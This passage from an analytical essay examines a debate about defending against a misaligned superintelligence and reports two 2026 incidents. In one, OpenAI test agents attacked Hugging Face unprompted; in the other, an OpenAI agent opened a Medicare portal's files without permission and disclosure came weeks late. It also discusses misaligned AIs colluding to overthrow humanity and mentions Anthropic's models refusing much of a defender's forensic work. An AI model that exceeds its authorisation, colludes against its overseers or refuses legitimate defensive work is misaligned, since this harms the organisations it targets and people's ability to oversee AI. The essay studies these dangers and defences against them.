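Demski's objection is strongest where only the AI can make a defence and people can't easily check the result, as with a vaccine that works in an unfamiliar way. The objection is weak for air filters, which a technician can test with a particle counter, and for valves that staff turn by hand. Software falls in between. Australia's Department of Home Affairs, in *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, warned government agencies that advanced AI would create a "vulnerability storm" by exposing old systems and weak security habits. But iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that, in the same advice, the department told agencies they could stay protected without the most advanced models. That is reassuring about today's attackers,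 but less so about a superintelligence, which might find flaws that only another very capable AI could repair.

### Is a six-month gap too large?

Buterin relies on the second-strongest AI to put defences in place while the strongest prepares its attack. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival could, with careful preparation, block any particular method of attack. But he fears that a rival six months behind would lose, since the stronger AI could think of a plan the defenders had missed or undermine their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the fastest period of progress. At least one of them would also need an AI that people could trust, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

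Davidson answered that physical construction slows the attacker as well. If rolling out infrastructure takes years and so does a takeover, a six-month delay seems tolerable. He concluded from this that governments should not merge all advanced AI development into one project, because a second company might make its AI safe where the first had failed.

The two positions rest on different assumptions about the speed of building. Suppose the attacker needs 24 months to build what it needs, the defender needs 12 months to install its defences, and the defender starts m months later. If AI makes all construction k times as fast, the defences are ready in time when

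m < (24 − 12)/k

At today's speed of construction, the defender can start up to a year late. If AI doubles that speed, the margin shrinks to six months, and if AI quadruples it, to three. Davidson's reply is convincing if factories and construction stay slow, but Kokotajlo's worry becomes more serious the more AI speeds them up. Davidson's reply also doesn't cover hacking and persuasion, which need little construction.

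Defenders gain far more time by starting before the danger is obvious than any of these gaps give them, but people rarely start that early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, asked in the discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such cases appeared.

A rival AI also helps only if it opposes the leader. Finnveden thinks that several superintelligences, if all were misaligned, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson sees no reason for them to side only with one another, since a single defector could expose the rest. Finnveden grants that this might happen but would not rely on it, because once AIs were capable enough, people probably could not tell which one was telling the truth.

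Despite these disagreements, Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI and hoping it is safe should not be the only plan, and that more time would help defenders. He wants governments to jointly regulate the most advanced AI.

### Two incidents from the defenders' side

The 2025 debate was about a hypothetical superintelligence. In 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations without being told to, and the defenders' experience provides some evidence on a much smaller scale.

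In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) puts the time inside the company's systems at about two and a half days.

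Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses AI to separate real warnings from routine noise, and that several warnings together revealed the attack. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity when the two companies' teams made contact. OpenAI says its own security team also discovered the unusual activity, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites reports that OpenAI employees began to see signs only on 18 and 19 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI identified itself on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack without being able to say who was responsible.

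The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and its published software was clean. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed.

Hugging Face had its own AI agents read the whole record of the attack to work out what had happened, which took hours instead of days. After Anthropic's models refused much of the work, the company used an open model on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company during the analysis. It now advises other defenders to test such a model before they need it. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

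Hugging Face's defence worked before anyone knew whether the attacker was a state, a criminal or a runaway experiment, which is good evidence for the overlap. Retaliation would have had to wait until the attacker was identified. But good defence wasn't the only reason the damage was limited. According to Forlini, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent wasn't trying to break things, and that it ran every destructive command to the company's cloud services only as a simulation. An agent trying to cause harm might have done much more in the same time.

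The Australian case went worse for the defenders. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened files without permission on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI found this on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It told nobody in the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for reports of security flaws. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, government staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

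| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The victim | The developer |
| How long it took | Within days | Nearly eight weeks, plus a month to tell the victim |
| What the agents reached | Some internal datasets and credentials | Aggregate statistics and internal files |
| What held | Public models and published software | Patient records, which the portal did not contain |

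The government's own monitoring did not detect the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might not have come to light without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would ask why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

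The hacked Medicare portal was separate from other systems, which limited the harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes it as an old, standalone system for aggregate data, and the deputy prime minister said Medicare itself was not compromised. The minister responsible has asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

The delays also show the value of having developers monitor their own tests, which victims can't do. After OpenAI began monitoring its tests in real time, it notified the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents. In November Albanese accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports compulsory, and his government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to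 mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Neither incident supports the idea that an AI will hold back when it is likely to fail. The agents had no powerful position to lose, and at Hugging Face they kept going despite thousands of failed actions. They resembled an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. The incidents can't show how a far more capable AI would behave if it had something to protect.

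### Measures for both dangers, and for one

| Measure | Against a hostile state | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, manual controls, offline backups | Useful | Useful, if the AI doesn't control them |
| Clean indoor air | Useful | Useful |
| Software patches | Useful | Useful, if people or other AIs can check them |
| Ability to work without a particular AI model | Useful if the supplier withdraws it | Useful if its owner has to switch it off |
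| Surviving nuclear forces, joint trade retaliation | Useful | Little use |
| Monitoring AI agents, compulsory incident reports | Little use, as a hostile state won't report its attacks | Useful |
| Hardened data centres | Useful | Can make the AI harder to stop |
| Authority for AI to defend networks alone | Faster defence | Gives the AI more control |

Network separation has the best evidence. In April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that an advanced AI model often could not get past barriers inside networks without human guidance. Newer models may need less help, so barriers probably delay an attack rather than stop it. The delay helps only if someone is watching the network, which Hugging Face was doing and the portal's operators were not.

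The ability to work without a particular AI model deserves more attention. Governments usually discuss it as protection against a foreign supplier, but if a hospital can run for a month without its AI, its owner can also switch the AI off at the first sign of trouble. Without that fallback, officials might hesitate to act on a warning because the shutdown would hurt patients.

None of the shared measures replaces work on the AI systems themselves. Kokotajlo would rather protect potential victims than hunt attackers when there is a choice, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks the world might tolerate misaligned AIs among the weaker systems, as long as the most powerful ones are trustworthy.

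Hardened data centres and autonomous network defence are the cases where the two aims conflict, because each protects a country from its rival by making it harder for people to intervene. A government could keep a physical power cutoff inside a hardened site, controlled by people who don't answer to the company that runs the AI. It could also let an AI block suspicious traffic on its own but require a person to approve anything that would be hard to undo, such as disconnecting a hospital. Waiting for approval would slow the defence against a fast attacker, so the government would have to decide in advance which delays its hospitals and power stations could survive.
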